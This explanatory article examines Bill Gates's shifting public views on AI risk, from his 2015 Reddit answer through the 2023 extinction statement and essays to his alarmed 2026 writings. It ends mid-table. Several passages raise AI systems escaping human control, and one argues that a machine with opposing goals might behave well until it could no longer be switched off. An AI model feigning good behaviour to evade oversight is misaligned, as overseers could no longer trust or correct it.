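# Bill Gates, the 2023 AI extinction statement and his claim that AI risks are manageable

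## What did Gates sign in 2023, and what had he said about AI before?

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft and by 2023 worked full time in philanthropy, mostly through his foundation. In July of that year, Fortune (2023) put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, at $13 billion. Gates had been meeting with OpenAI's team since 2016.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement on the risk that AI could drive humanity to extinction. Gates signed it. On 11 July he published an essay titled "The risks of AI are real but manageable". Henshall (2023) reported in *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* that Gates expected a future less grim than some people did and less rosy than others did. In August 2026 he published a much darker essay, in which he wanted the risks to become "the world's top priority",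 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). Readers could see this sequence as a contradiction, a gap between belief and conduct, or a change of mind. Which reading fits depends largely on what exactly he signed, when he signed it, and what he had said about AI in the previous eight years.

### The Reddit answer of 2015

Gates said publicly in 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. He took questions from users of the discussion site Reddit on 28 January, the same day Engadget published *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). One user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet activity might protect people from it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins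 Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reprinted the exchange, in which Gates did not address encryption and wrote: "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence."

In the rest of the answer, Gates said that machines would first do a lot of jobs for people without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he said, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Elon Musk and some others on this, and said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Musk had recently pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research into the dangers of AI. The institute later organised the 2023 pause letter, which Gates opposed.

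In 2015 he did not give a probability of harm, or explain how it would come about or what anyone should do about it. Despite his worry, in the same session he described Microsoft's Personal Agent project, software that would remember things for its users and help them choose what to pay attention to.

### The March essay

Eight years later, Gates was much more enthusiastic. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, he wrote that two demonstrations of technology in his lifetime had struck him as revolutionary. The first, in 1980, was of the graphical user interface, which replaced typed commands with windows and icons. The second came from OpenAI. In mid-2022 he had challenged the company to train a model to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American high school students, by answering questions it had not been specifically trained to answer. He thought this would take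 two or three years. By September the model had answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and an outside examiner gave its whole exam the top mark.

Prakash (2023), in *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’*, reported on the essay the day it appeared, 21 March, and described Gates as famously optimistic about AI. Most of the essay is optimistic. Gates ranked AI with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. He hoped it would help health workers in poor countries, where most of the five million children who die before age five each year are born. He also expected teaching software to bring schools, within five to ten years, the benefits that computers had so far failed to bring. He did not trust the market to bring these benefits to the poor, and wanted governments and philanthropists to step in.

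Late in the essay, Gates discussed the risks of AI. Some are technical faults, such as a chatbot recommending hotels that do not exist, and he expected developers to fix most of these in less than two years. Another risk is that people will use AI for malign ends, which he considered a problem for governments and companies to address together. He then turned to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them. He wrote that a machine could "possibly" decide that humans are a threat, conclude that its interests differ from ours, or stop caring about us, but that this problem was "no more urgent today than it was before" the advances of the preceding months.

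His reasoning was based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can learn any task or subject. He argued that once developers find such a general learning algorithm and run it at computer speed, the result will be enormously powerful, because signals in the brain move at a hundred-thousandth of the speed of signals in silicon. He thought AGI would probably be able to set its own goals, which might conflict with humanity's. He asked whether people should try to prevent its development, but left the question open. He thought AGI could be anywhere from a decade to a century away, and that recent breakthroughs had not brought it substantially closer, because AI still could not control the physical world or set its own goals.

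That judgement compares the problem's urgency at two moments but does not settle how urgent it was at either. Someone who in 2015 could not see why others were unconcerned might well think nothing had changed and still be concerned. The judgement does separate Gates from people whom the new models had alarmed, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton had believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but by that spring he no longer did. Gates's own estimate covered a wide range, though its near end was much closer than the "few decades" after a first wave of automation that he had in mind in 2015.

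### The pause letter

Later in March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for six months. More than a thousand people signed, including Musk. Gates briefly seemed to have signed too. In a correction posted on Twitter on 29 March, a user wrote that Gates's signature was fake and had already been removed, along with others in the names of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Xi Jinping (Birdwatch Archive, 2023).

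On 3 April, Gates gave his real view in a Reuters interview carried by Gulf News. "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges," he said. He said he did not understand who the signatories thought could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why they should. He also said that AI had huge benefits and that the task was to identify the "tricky areas". Most of this is about whether a pause could work, and only his question about why they should stop is about whether a workable pause would be desirable.

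He added a second objection in an interview that ABC published on 8 May, three weeks before the extinction statement. Bove (2023) reported in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research* that Gates thought a pause by the "good guys" alone would be self-defeating, since everyone else would carry on. He said everyone was scared that a bad actor might get hold of the technology, and gave AI-driven cyberattacks as the example. When the interviewer asked whether he could guarantee that the good guys would get there first, he replied that stopping them would guarantee the opposite. This argument is about people misusing AI. It does not address a machine that escapes everyone's control, which would be dangerous whoever had built it.

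Gates also had a connection, through Microsoft, to OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from the letter, which set OpenAI's latest model as its limit. Microsoft had invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI that January, according to *‘It won’t solve the challenges’* (Pringle, 2023). That is a reason to examine his objections closely, but people without the same tie made them as well. Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers, told CNN that he had not signed the letter because people in China would not stop if people in America did. He later signed the extinction statement, so Gates was not alone in signing it after refusing to sign the letter.

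### The extinction statement

The text is 22 words long. It calls for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a "global priority" and work to reduce it, as with other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the text didn't specify what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do it.

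The statement compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, so someone can sign it without thinking that extinction is likely or near, or that AI is exactly as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further. Its heading warned that the risk was "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called in it for the same level of effort that the world had put into avoiding nuclear war. The signatories put their names only to the one-sentence statement, not to the press release. At least one of them, the Harvard security specialist Bruce Schneier, had read even that sentence loosely. He explained afterwards on his blog that he had concentrated on the comparison and not on the word "extinction".

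The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* still opens with a preamble, more than twice as long as the statement itself, that explains its purpose. CAIS writes there that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public increasingly discuss many urgent risks from AI, but that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. The statement was meant to overcome that obstacle, open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. Common knowledge goes further than private agreement, because each person also knows that the others hold the view, and knows that they know. Hendrycks told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, who had until then expressed such worries only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

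David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) adopted it to bring together people who disagreed about which risks mattered or what to do about them. Hendrycks told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would have diluted the message. He also told Fortune that people might object to small details in a longer text, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. Meyer argued that the lack of detail attracted executives like Altman because the statement talked up the power of their technology without committing them to anything that might limit their options. He also thought it turned attention away from harms already visible, such as propaganda and bias. A week later, CAIS in effect replied to this second criticism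 in its *AI Safety Newsletter*. It wrote that extinction was one of several risks that needed attention, and it backed proposals to make developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause.

Both sides of that argument agree that the wording made the statement easy to sign. A signature is good evidence that the signatory thought preventing extinction from AI was worth serious public effort, but poor evidence of any more specific view. Gates's signature does not show whether he still held the view he had expressed ten weeks earlier, that recent progress had not made loss of control more urgent.

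### When he signed

CAIS first sent the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then spread to the large AI companies, where some employees signed. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or through personal contact, a sensible precaution after the forgeries on the pause letter. More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. More signed afterwards, and someone helping the organisers explained online that the team was adding names after checking that each person was notable enough and that the signature was real, which could take days.

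None of the first-day accounts mention Gates. CAIS's press release listed a former president of Estonia and an inventor of internet telephony among the notable signatories, but not Gates. He is also missing from the reports by Roose, Meyer and DW, and from a list of famous signatories that a reader compiled on an internet forum that day. This suggests he had not yet signed, since CAIS would very likely have publicized his signature. But the evidence is weak, because CAIS also left him out of its newsletter the following week, when he had almost certainly signed.

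Copies of the list are better evidence. On the current page Gates is eighth, after the computer scientist Dawn Song and the congressman Ted Lieu and just before Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Loosley (2023), in *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"*, pasted the top of the list into a message to an Australian mailing list at 12:29 UTC on 31 May, with Zhang directly after Song. An archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from 15:07 UTC that day has the same order, and Gates is not among the hundreds of names that follow. The copy ends at a button for showing more names, so he could in principle have been further down, but he was not in his current place.

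The next evidence comes from the same forum discussion, where a commenter wrote that Gates had apparently signed, linking to a post on the CAIS Twitter account. The post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 17:29 UTC on 1 June. Wong (2023), in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, published in The Atlantic on 2 June, then named Gates beside Altman as if both had signed on the Tuesday of the release. Tech.co's *Another Open Letter Pleading Tech to Mitigate the Risks of AI* also lists him but is undated.

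So his name most probably went up between the afternoon of 31 May and the early evening of 1 June, a gap of a little over 26 hours. He may have sent in his signature earlier and waited for the checks, so he could have signed in May, but the evidence does not establish that he did. The safest description is that Gates joined the statement within days of its release and was not part of the group that launched it.

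His entry on the list consists of his name, the affiliation "Gates Ventures" (his private office), and the category "Other Notable Figures". The list has no space for reasons for signing, and it is unclear whether Gates ever gave any elsewhere.

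## Does the July 2023 essay contradict the extinction statement?

Gates gave no reasons with his signature, but less than six weeks after his name appeared on the statement, he published an essay on what could go wrong with AI. Its title calls the risks "real but manageable", which sounds far calmer than the extinction statement. Whether the two positions conflict depends on which risks he meant and what he meant by "manageable".

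### The July essay

In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, Gates discussed five risks that he thought were already present or soon would be. They were the concerns he heard and read most often, and he shared many of them. For four of the five, he pointed to an earlier technology or danger that people had learned to handle.

| Risk | Main remedies | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and misinformation that could sway elections | People learn to doubt what they see and hear; software detects fakes; laws set out which deepfakes are legal and how to label them | Email scams, which most people learned to spot |
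| Cyberattacks, and an arms race in cyberweapons between states | Security teams use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals do; governments consider a global body for AI | Nuclear non-proliferation |
| Job losses | Governments and businesses support and retrain workers | Personal computers and word processing |
| Bias and invented facts | Developers teach models to tell fact from fiction and build in human values; users check the output | None |
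| Students who no longer learn to write | Teachers bring AI into lessons and have students check its facts | Electronic calculators |

Gates did not promise that these remedies would work completely. He expected a long contest between people who make fakes and people who detect them, and wrote, "It won't be a perfect success, but we won't be helpless either." He thought AI's effect on jobs would be at least as big as the personal computer's but less dramatic than the Industrial Revolution's. He disagreed with some researchers who believed that language models would always invent facts.

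He wrote that the best reason to believe people could manage AI's risks was that they had managed the risks of earlier technologies. The first car crash came soon after the first cars, and people responded with speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws rather than a ban. He compared the AI of 2023 to cars before seat belts. He also wrote that people had ended up better off after the arrival of personal computers and the internet, despite a lot of turbulence.

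Near the start, Gates set aside the longer-term risks, writing that he was not dealing with an AI that can learn any subject or task. He briefly repeated his March questions about such a system and his estimate that it was a decade to a century away. He then moved on because thinking about these risks "should not come at the expense of the more immediate ones".

That view concerns how to divide attention and does not imply that the longer-term risks are small. Gates had separated the two kinds of danger before without dismissing either. In an earlier interview with the journalist Steven Levy, he said the threat AI might pose to society or to human survival was "definitely important to worry about". He then distinguished job losses, which he thought could become a serious problem in 20 to 30 years, from the longer-term problem of strong AI, an older name for AI with general intelligence.

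### What each position commits him to

Someone who signs the Center for AI Safety's sentence accepts that the risk of extinction from AI is large enough to deserve priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also accept that effort can reduce the risk, since there would be no point in prioritizing work that could not succeed. They do not have to accept any particular probability, date or policy. Every signatory who means the sentence literally therefore already thinks the risk is manageable to some degree, which is consistent with Gates's claim in the July 2023 essay.

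Calling a risk "manageable" can mean that people can manage it if they act, or that they will manage it without unusual effort. Only the second meaning conflicts with the extinction statement, because a risk that people will manage with ordinary effort does not need to be a global priority.

An invented example shows how a risk can be both reducible and a priority. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that a major international effort would cut it to 0.5%. The expected number of deaths is the population multiplied by the probability. For 8 billion people it falls from 160 million to 40 million, so the effort saves 120 million expected lives:

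(0.02 − 0.005) × 8,000,000,000 = 120,000,000

The value of the effort depends on how much lower the risk is with it than without it. The effort would save nobody if it could not lower the 2% at all, or if the risk was going to fall to 0.5% anyway. Someone who believed the risk would fall anyway would have no reason to sign. Between those extremes, the more manageable the risk is, the stronger the case for working on it. This calculation counts only people alive now, and anyone who also cares about future generations would put the stakes higher.

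Most of what Gates wrote in July fits the claim that people can manage the risks if they act. He was "optimistic that they can be managed", and added that "we need to move fast". He wanted governments to build up expertise in AI, write new laws and decide how far to work with other countries, and he wanted companies to keep the technology away from criminals and terrorists. But governments and companies do much of this for any important new technology. Only the global body for AI that he suggested, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, comes near the scale of effort put into preventing nuclear war. Ordinary effort may be enough for deepfakes and AI-written homework, but Gates would contradict the extinction statement if he thought it was also enough to prevent extinction.

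It is also possible that Gates never accepted the statement literally. Schneier, another signatory, has said publicly that he did not. Two days after the release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the headlines had surprised him, and added, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought it posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, one worth taking seriously but not panicking over, and believed he was signing a statement to that effect. In a talk the month before, he had grouped AI with nuclear weapons and synthetic biology as technologies whose misuse could be catastrophic for society. When he read the statement, he put the three dangers it names in the same category and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar".

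Schneier still thought people should worry about catastrophes from AI and robots, because such systems act directly on the physical world and one flaw can expose every system of the same type at once. But he agreed with three critics of the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was a long way off, and that more urgent harms deserved more weight. He finished by writing that he should learn not to sign group statements.

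Since Schneier, a security specialist, signed the statement while rejecting the word "extinction", Gates's signature alone cannot show that he thought extinction was a real possibility. In June, Schneier held that the risk was serious, that there was no cause for panic and that nearer harms should come first, which is close to the position Gates took in July. Gates's own words are better evidence that he took extinction seriously. In March he described how a machine might decide that humans were a threat, and in July he raised the possibility again unprompted.

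### Does the reassurance cover extinction?

In the first paragraph of the July 2023 essay, Gates asked about lost jobs and elections, and then what would happen if a future AI decided that it no longer needed humans and wanted to get rid of them. He called these all fair questions and wrote that there was "a good reason to think that we can deal with them". His reason was that people had controlled the threats from major innovations before.

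The essay's opening covers extinction, but its detailed arguments do not. A few paragraphs later, Gates excluded the only kind of AI that could plausibly have the goal of eliminating people. His remedies, such as detection software and retraining, would do little against an AI that people can no longer stop. His second theme, that AI can help manage the problems it causes, is also weaker when applied to loss of control. A bank can use AI to catch fraud because it trusts the AI, but when people lose control of an AI, its trustworthiness is in doubt.

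The essay makes most sense if its title and conclusion apply to the five risks and Gates used the opening question as a loose way to acknowledge public fear. On that reading, the essay doesn't contradict the extinction statement, because they are about different dangers. If Gates meant the opening question literally, the two are still logically consistent, since he claimed only that people can deal with the problem. But his confidence that people can deal with the risk of extinction would then depend entirely on the argument from precedent, which he rejected three years later.

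### Precedent and disasters that allow no second try

In most of the cases Gates chose, people learned from failure. Drivers crashed, and legislators then wrote the rules of the road. People lost money to email scams, and their neighbours became more careful. This works when each failure is small enough that people can still learn from it. Nobody would be left to write safety standards after an extinction, so a long record of recovering from accidents is poor evidence about extinction risk.

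Arguing from a record of survival has another problem. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the dangers were slight or people were lucky, because extinction would have left no one to look back.

The standard of success also differs. Gates could reasonably accept an imperfect defence against deepfakes, because an election can survive some lies. Engineers who cut the rate of car crashes by three-quarters would also have managed their problem well. In the invented example, a successful effort still leaves a 0.5% chance that everyone dies, and it is much less clear that anyone should call that risk "managed".

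Nuclear weapons are a better comparison than cars, because an all-out nuclear war would also leave little chance to learn. Gates wrote that the non-proliferation regime, for all its faults, had prevented the nuclear war his generation grew up fearing. But this is one case, and it is hard to tell how much was due to non-proliferation and how much to deterrence or luck. People also knew what they were trying to prevent, because they had seen what two bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. And non-proliferation works by restricting who may have the technology, so it is a precedent for restraint as much as for adaptation.

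Hendrycks used the same precedent to argue for alarm. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, he pointed to the world's successful cooperation to reduce the risks of nuclear war and called for an equal effort on AI. He and Gates could agree on that history, but Hendrycks took it to show how much work success had required, while Gates took it to show that success was possible. They also differed in emphasis when comparing present and future risks. Hendrycks wanted people who were grappling with immediate risks to confront the threat to human existence too, while Gates worried that the immediate risks would get too little attention.

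The best reply to the objection about second tries is that people may be able to learn from weaker AI systems before any system can cause a disaster. Schneier quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines" to appear long before truly dangerous ones, and merely grumpy or annoying machines before those. Schneier concluded that people would see new security risks coming well before they arrived. If so, by the time a system could threaten everyone, engineers and regulators would have years of experience with weaker ones that misbehaved in small ways. Precedent would then be relevant after all, because the early failures would be survivable.

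This reply has force, but it assumes that progress will be gradual enough for weaker systems to spend some time in use, that their failures will resemble the dangerous ones, and that people will act on what they see. The second assumption is the most doubtful. A machine with goals opposed to its makers' would have a reason to behave well while they could still switch it off, so good behaviour might mean that the machine is safe or that it is waiting. The reply therefore supports the claim that people could avoid extinction if they studied the warnings closely and responded in time, but not the idea that things will work out as they did with cars. Studying the warnings and responding to them takes sustained effort, which is what the extinction statement asks for.

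### Belief and conduct

Even if Gates's beliefs were consistent, he could have acted against them. The obvious things to check are his opposition to a pause in AI development and how he spent his money.

He repeated that opposition in the July essay's discussion of cyberattacks. He wrote that people should not try to temporarily stop others from using new developments in AI, because cybercriminals would keep making new tools, and so would people who wanted to use AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. He argued that defenders therefore had to keep up the same pace.

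The extinction statement did not require him to think otherwise. A person can regard a danger as a priority and still reject a particular measure as useless or harmful. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer, while their companies were building more powerful AI. They may have been inconsistent, but they plainly did not read the statement as a promise to stop building it.

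Still, someone who calls a danger a global priority and rejects the best-known proposal for reducing it might be expected to prefer another. In July, Gates offered none aimed at preventing extinction. He suggested the global body to keep governments from racing to build cyberweapons, although it could in principle take on more. He also seems to have objected partly because he doubted the proposal was feasible. In August 2026, Gizmodo reported, he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but did not expect one.

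Because Gates is so wealthy, whether he funds work on AI risk is a harder test of his concern than it is for most signatories. When his name appeared on the list, readers of an internet forum asked whether he would donate to prevent extinction from AI. One replied that Gates had been publicly concerned since at least 2015 and, as far as that reader knew, had not yet funded anything to address the risk.

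The clearest exception is a Gates Foundation grant to LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal led by Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the extinction statement. LawZero (2025) announced on 25 August 2025 that the grant was for developing safety benchmarks and algorithms. It is trying to build "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain data and form trustworthy hypotheses instead of imitating people and pursuing goals. LawZero hopes the system could act as a guardrail on AI systems that act on their own, which makes this a grant for work on loss of control. It also hopes to use the system for scientific research and drug discovery, which are closer to the foundation's usual interests.

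LawZero did not disclose the amount of the Gates Foundation's grant. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that the non-profit had raised $30 million by its launch in June 2025 and more than $35 million when the grant was announced. The grant was therefore probably not much above $5 million, and it may have been less if other donors contributed to the increase.

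The foundation has since committed far more to spreading the benefits of AI. On 15 September 2026 it pledged $1 billion over two years; a $5 million grant would be 0.5% of that. 江 (2026) reported in *盖茨基金会承诺投入10亿美元，推动公平普惠的AI发展与应用*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper, that about 40% should go to education and 40% to health, with 10% each for agriculture and for digital infrastructure such as language datasets. These shares account for the whole pledge, and none is for preventing catastrophes. Pollard (2026) wrote for the Associated Press, in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, that the foundation was focused less on funding safeguards than on widening access to what Gates considers the technology's benefits.

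Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another rich signatory, has spent his money differently. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up the foundation Good Ventures. Its *Grants Database* lists grants made in June 2025 under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", including $2.8 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. The same month, under the wider heading of global catastrophic risks, the foundation gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

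The Gates Foundation's *Committed grants* database lists grants going back to 1994, but it leaves out direct charitable contracts and anything Gates spends himself or through his private office, Gates Ventures. He may have paid for work on extinction risk that no public record shows, so the evidence supports only the claim that his known spending on it was small and came late.

Gates's small spending on extinction risk need not contradict his signature. The statement calls for a global priority, and the world can treat a problem as a priority without every donor paying for it. Gates has spent decades building an organisation that knows about vaccines and poverty, and he could reasonably think his money did more good there while governments and AI companies dealt with extinction risk. That defence would be stronger if he had pressed them to do so, but in July 2023 he asked them mainly to deal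 with deepfakes, security, jobs and education. He broke no commitment he had made by signing, but his conduct suggests that in 2023 he supported work on extinction risk more than he made it a priority of his own.

That had begun to change by the autumn of 2026. Olson (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios on 15 October that Gates was considering "a major deployment of his resources" on AI safety and was personally pressing business leaders on the subject, but had not yet decided what form the campaign would take.

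## How have Gates's views changed since 2023?

By the time Gates was considering that campaign, he was much less calm about AI than he had been in his July 2023 essay. The change is clearest in 2026. In January he was still optimistic about AI, with reservations, but by August he thought that, on its current course, AI would very probably do more harm than good.

### The January 2026 letter

In his annual letter of 9 January 2026, "Optimism with Footnotes", Gates wrote that he remained an optimist because AI would speed up innovation (Pringle, 2026, *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, Fortune). His footnotes were doubts about whether a richer world would give more to people in need, spread the inventions that reduce inequality, and limit the disruption AI causes.

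Gates expected AI to change society more than anything else humans have made, and to bring challenges very different from those of past innovations. He saw no upper limit to its intelligence. He wrote that when people predict AGI too early and it doesn't arrive on time, they create the false impression that it never will.

Gates named two big challenges for the next decade, misuse by bad actors and the disruption of jobs. He recalled his 2015 talk warning that the world was not ready for a pandemic, and wrote that proper preparation would have greatly reduced the suffering from Covid. He now saw an even greater risk than a natural pandemic: a non-government group could use open-source AI, which anyone can download and alter, to design a biological weapon.

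The extinction statement puts AI beside pandemics as a priority, and in this letter Gates ranked the misuse of AI above a natural pandemic in his own words. He did not mention extinction or machines escaping human control. The omission is only weak evidence that he was unconcerned, because most of the letter is about child deaths, aid budgets, climate and health care, and his foundation had funded LawZero's work on loss of control the previous August.

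Covid is also an awkward precedent for an optimist, because people were warned beforehand and did too little. The examples in the July 2023 essay were mostly of people coping with new dangers. Gates still based his optimism partly on people's ability to anticipate problems and prepare for them.

### What alarmed him

In March 2023, Gates called two demonstrations revolutionary. In August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he added a third experience: looking closely that year at Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. Coding is the subject he knows best, and he said such systems were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am".

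He also thought the industry was ignoring its own warning signs. He told GeekWire that for years people in AI had described points at which they would stop and think hard before going further. These were making bioweapons easier to build, making cyberattacks easier to launch, creating machines that people depend on emotionally, eliminating many jobs, and losing control of the technology. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said.

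In September he told the podcast host Ezra Klein that AI had crossed the thresholds for cyberattacks and bioweapons early in the year. His evidence, as summarised in *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026), was that models were finding security flaws in code that people had checked for more than 20 years, and that small groups could now design new pathogens, which only states could do before. Nobody had agreed exactly where these thresholds lay, so his claim is a judgement rather than a measurement.

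### The August 2026 essay

On 26 August Gates published "The turbulent AI era is here" on his website, where the page is titled *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026). *L’era turbolenta dell’AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali* (2026) is a complete Italian translation.

Gates used the phrase "the world's top priority" for the questions of how to use AI to make life fairer, how to keep it from widening the gap between rich and poor, and how to protect the people it could hurt most. The phrase resembles the extinction statement's "global priority", but he did not mention extinction. The three risks he discussed were permanent job losses, greater power to do harm, and damage to children's development and human relationships.

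#### Why past innovations mislead

Gates argued that people underestimate AI partly because they compare it with earlier technologies. The personal computer took twenty years to change work significantly, because developers had to write software, prices had to fall and people had to learn the tools. AI runs on devices people already own, understands ordinary language and can learn a job from the same training video as a human worker. Americans' move from farms to offices took generations and created new jobs that needed human thought, but AI can do that thinking too. He expected AI to affect law, medicine, software and manufacturing within about a decade.

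This reverses his July 2023 view that AI would change work less dramatically than the Industrial Revolution did. But his new argument is mostly about speed and employment, and he did not say it corrected his earlier reasoning about extinction.

Gates still thought past regulation was worth copying, though he had lost confidence that people would adapt in time. He wanted a new international organisation to borrow from nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. In the Klein interview he compared AI with drugs, aircraft and cars, all of which must meet safety rules.

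#### Loss of control and a slowdown

Gates gave loss of control one short paragraph at the end of his discussion of harmful uses, and promised to return to the subject. He wrote that AI systems already sometimes behave in ways their designers did not intend, and that stronger models might turn against people's interests, so that "we could lose control". Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* has the English wording.

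He devoted even less space to a slowdown. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* quotes him as writing that he would "likely support" a "credible plan for slowing down AI advances globally". He did not think that would happen, because he believed geopolitical and economic incentives too strongly favour moving at full speed.

In 2023 Gates asked why anyone should stop. By 2026 he thought people needed time to prepare for the upheaval, but he still doubted that the world would agree to stop. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that, a month before the essay, more than 1,100 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed. A credible plan of the kind Gates had in mind would need such tools.

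#### New institutions

Gates's highest priority was a new system for managing the transition. Each country would need a body able to set priorities across government departments, because a labour ministry might understand unemployment but not security. Without one, Gates warned, an AI-enabled attack could succeed because nobody thought it was their job to stop it. He pointed out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government carried out its biggest reorganisation since the Second World War just to improve national security. He thought AI would require much more.

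Gates's main proposal now included an international organisation, which he had suggested in July 2023 only as a remedy for cyberweapons. It would need some cooperation between the United States and China. He also wanted to reserve some jobs for humans and to tax robots and AI use, a version of the robot tax he had first suggested nine years earlier.

#### His financial interests

Gates acknowledged that he had benefited enormously from the technology industry and still had financial ties to it, despite diversifying his investments. As chair of the Gates Foundation, he was also working with Microsoft and other AI companies. He wrote that any profits from his investments would go to the foundation, and that readers could decide whether these ties biased his views.

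These ties explain his 2023 objections to a pause better than his 2026 position, because taxes on AI and compulsory monitoring would cost the industry money. Dramatic warnings can still advertise how powerful a product is, as Meyer argued about the extinction statement. But Gates told GeekWire that employees at AI companies who admitted the dangers were told they were hurting their company's image while it was trying to raise trillions of dollars.

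### The interviews

Gates was blunter in conversation. He told Axios that there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on AI's current course, and that risks from cyberattacks, biology, human relationships and loss of control were all flashing yellow or red. "Net negative" means only that the harm outweighs the good, which could happen through unemployment and crime without any threat to human survival. But he thought AI would do more good than harm in the poorest countries, which are short of doctors, teachers and farm advisers.

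Gates spoke more directly about loss of control to GeekWire. He had previously expected it to become a concern "many years from now" but was no longer convinced. He cited a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems improve, and that sufficiently advanced ones might work against their makers. Gates was struck that such experts doubted whether people could stay in control.

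He also described a standoff among AI companies, saying people had told him they might slow down if everyone else did. In 2023 he had treated this kind of problem as an objection to a pause, but now he wanted governments to solve it, for example by requiring monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, including free ones. In June President Trump had signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. Gates said "the whole thing seems so empty to me" and wanted to know what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen when a model crossed it.

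In excerpts from a television interview released on 25 September, Gates said AI was powerful enough to drive events that cause "a billion deaths", or about one person in eight (Scribner, 2026, *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*). But he also said it was "pretty hard to get to 100%", so even at his most alarmed, he thought killing everyone would be difficult. However, he was talking about people with ill intent using AI, and his answer does not settle what he thought a hostile machine could do.

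On 3 December he described another way people might lose control of AI. He expected societies to rely on AI to watch for cyberattacks and protect power grids and financial systems, and he called the idea of an "off switch" for these AI systems a misconception. Bragg (2026) reported in *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* that switching them off could cut power to hospitals or disable a country's cyber defences. People could then be stuck with a system they no longer trusted, even if it had no goals of its own.

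### The letter to Congress

The next day Gates published *My open letter to Congress about AI*, with seven steps for the first 100 days of the new US Congress. In it he called the analogy with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading". In August he had written that his feelings about the speed of innovation were "more complicated" when it came to AI. In December he wrote that he had always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, but "With AI, my feelings are different."

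He asked Congress to make companies share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and to give regulators power to enforce restrictions. He also wanted a ban on releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards (Fried, 2026, *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*). These measures would add much of what he had found missing from Trump's testing programme.

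None of the seven steps is a pause. Fried reported that Gates also endorsed two recent essays proposing restrictions and safety standards for AI, one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the other by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

Gates is still enthusiastic about using AI. *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists the first two steps he proposes: lawmakers and their staff should use AI in their own work, and Congress should fund trials of it in public services.

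### What changed and what stayed the same

| Question | 2015 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is loss of control a real danger? | Yes, superintelligence would be a concern | Yes, it is possible | Yes, and experts may be unable to prevent it |
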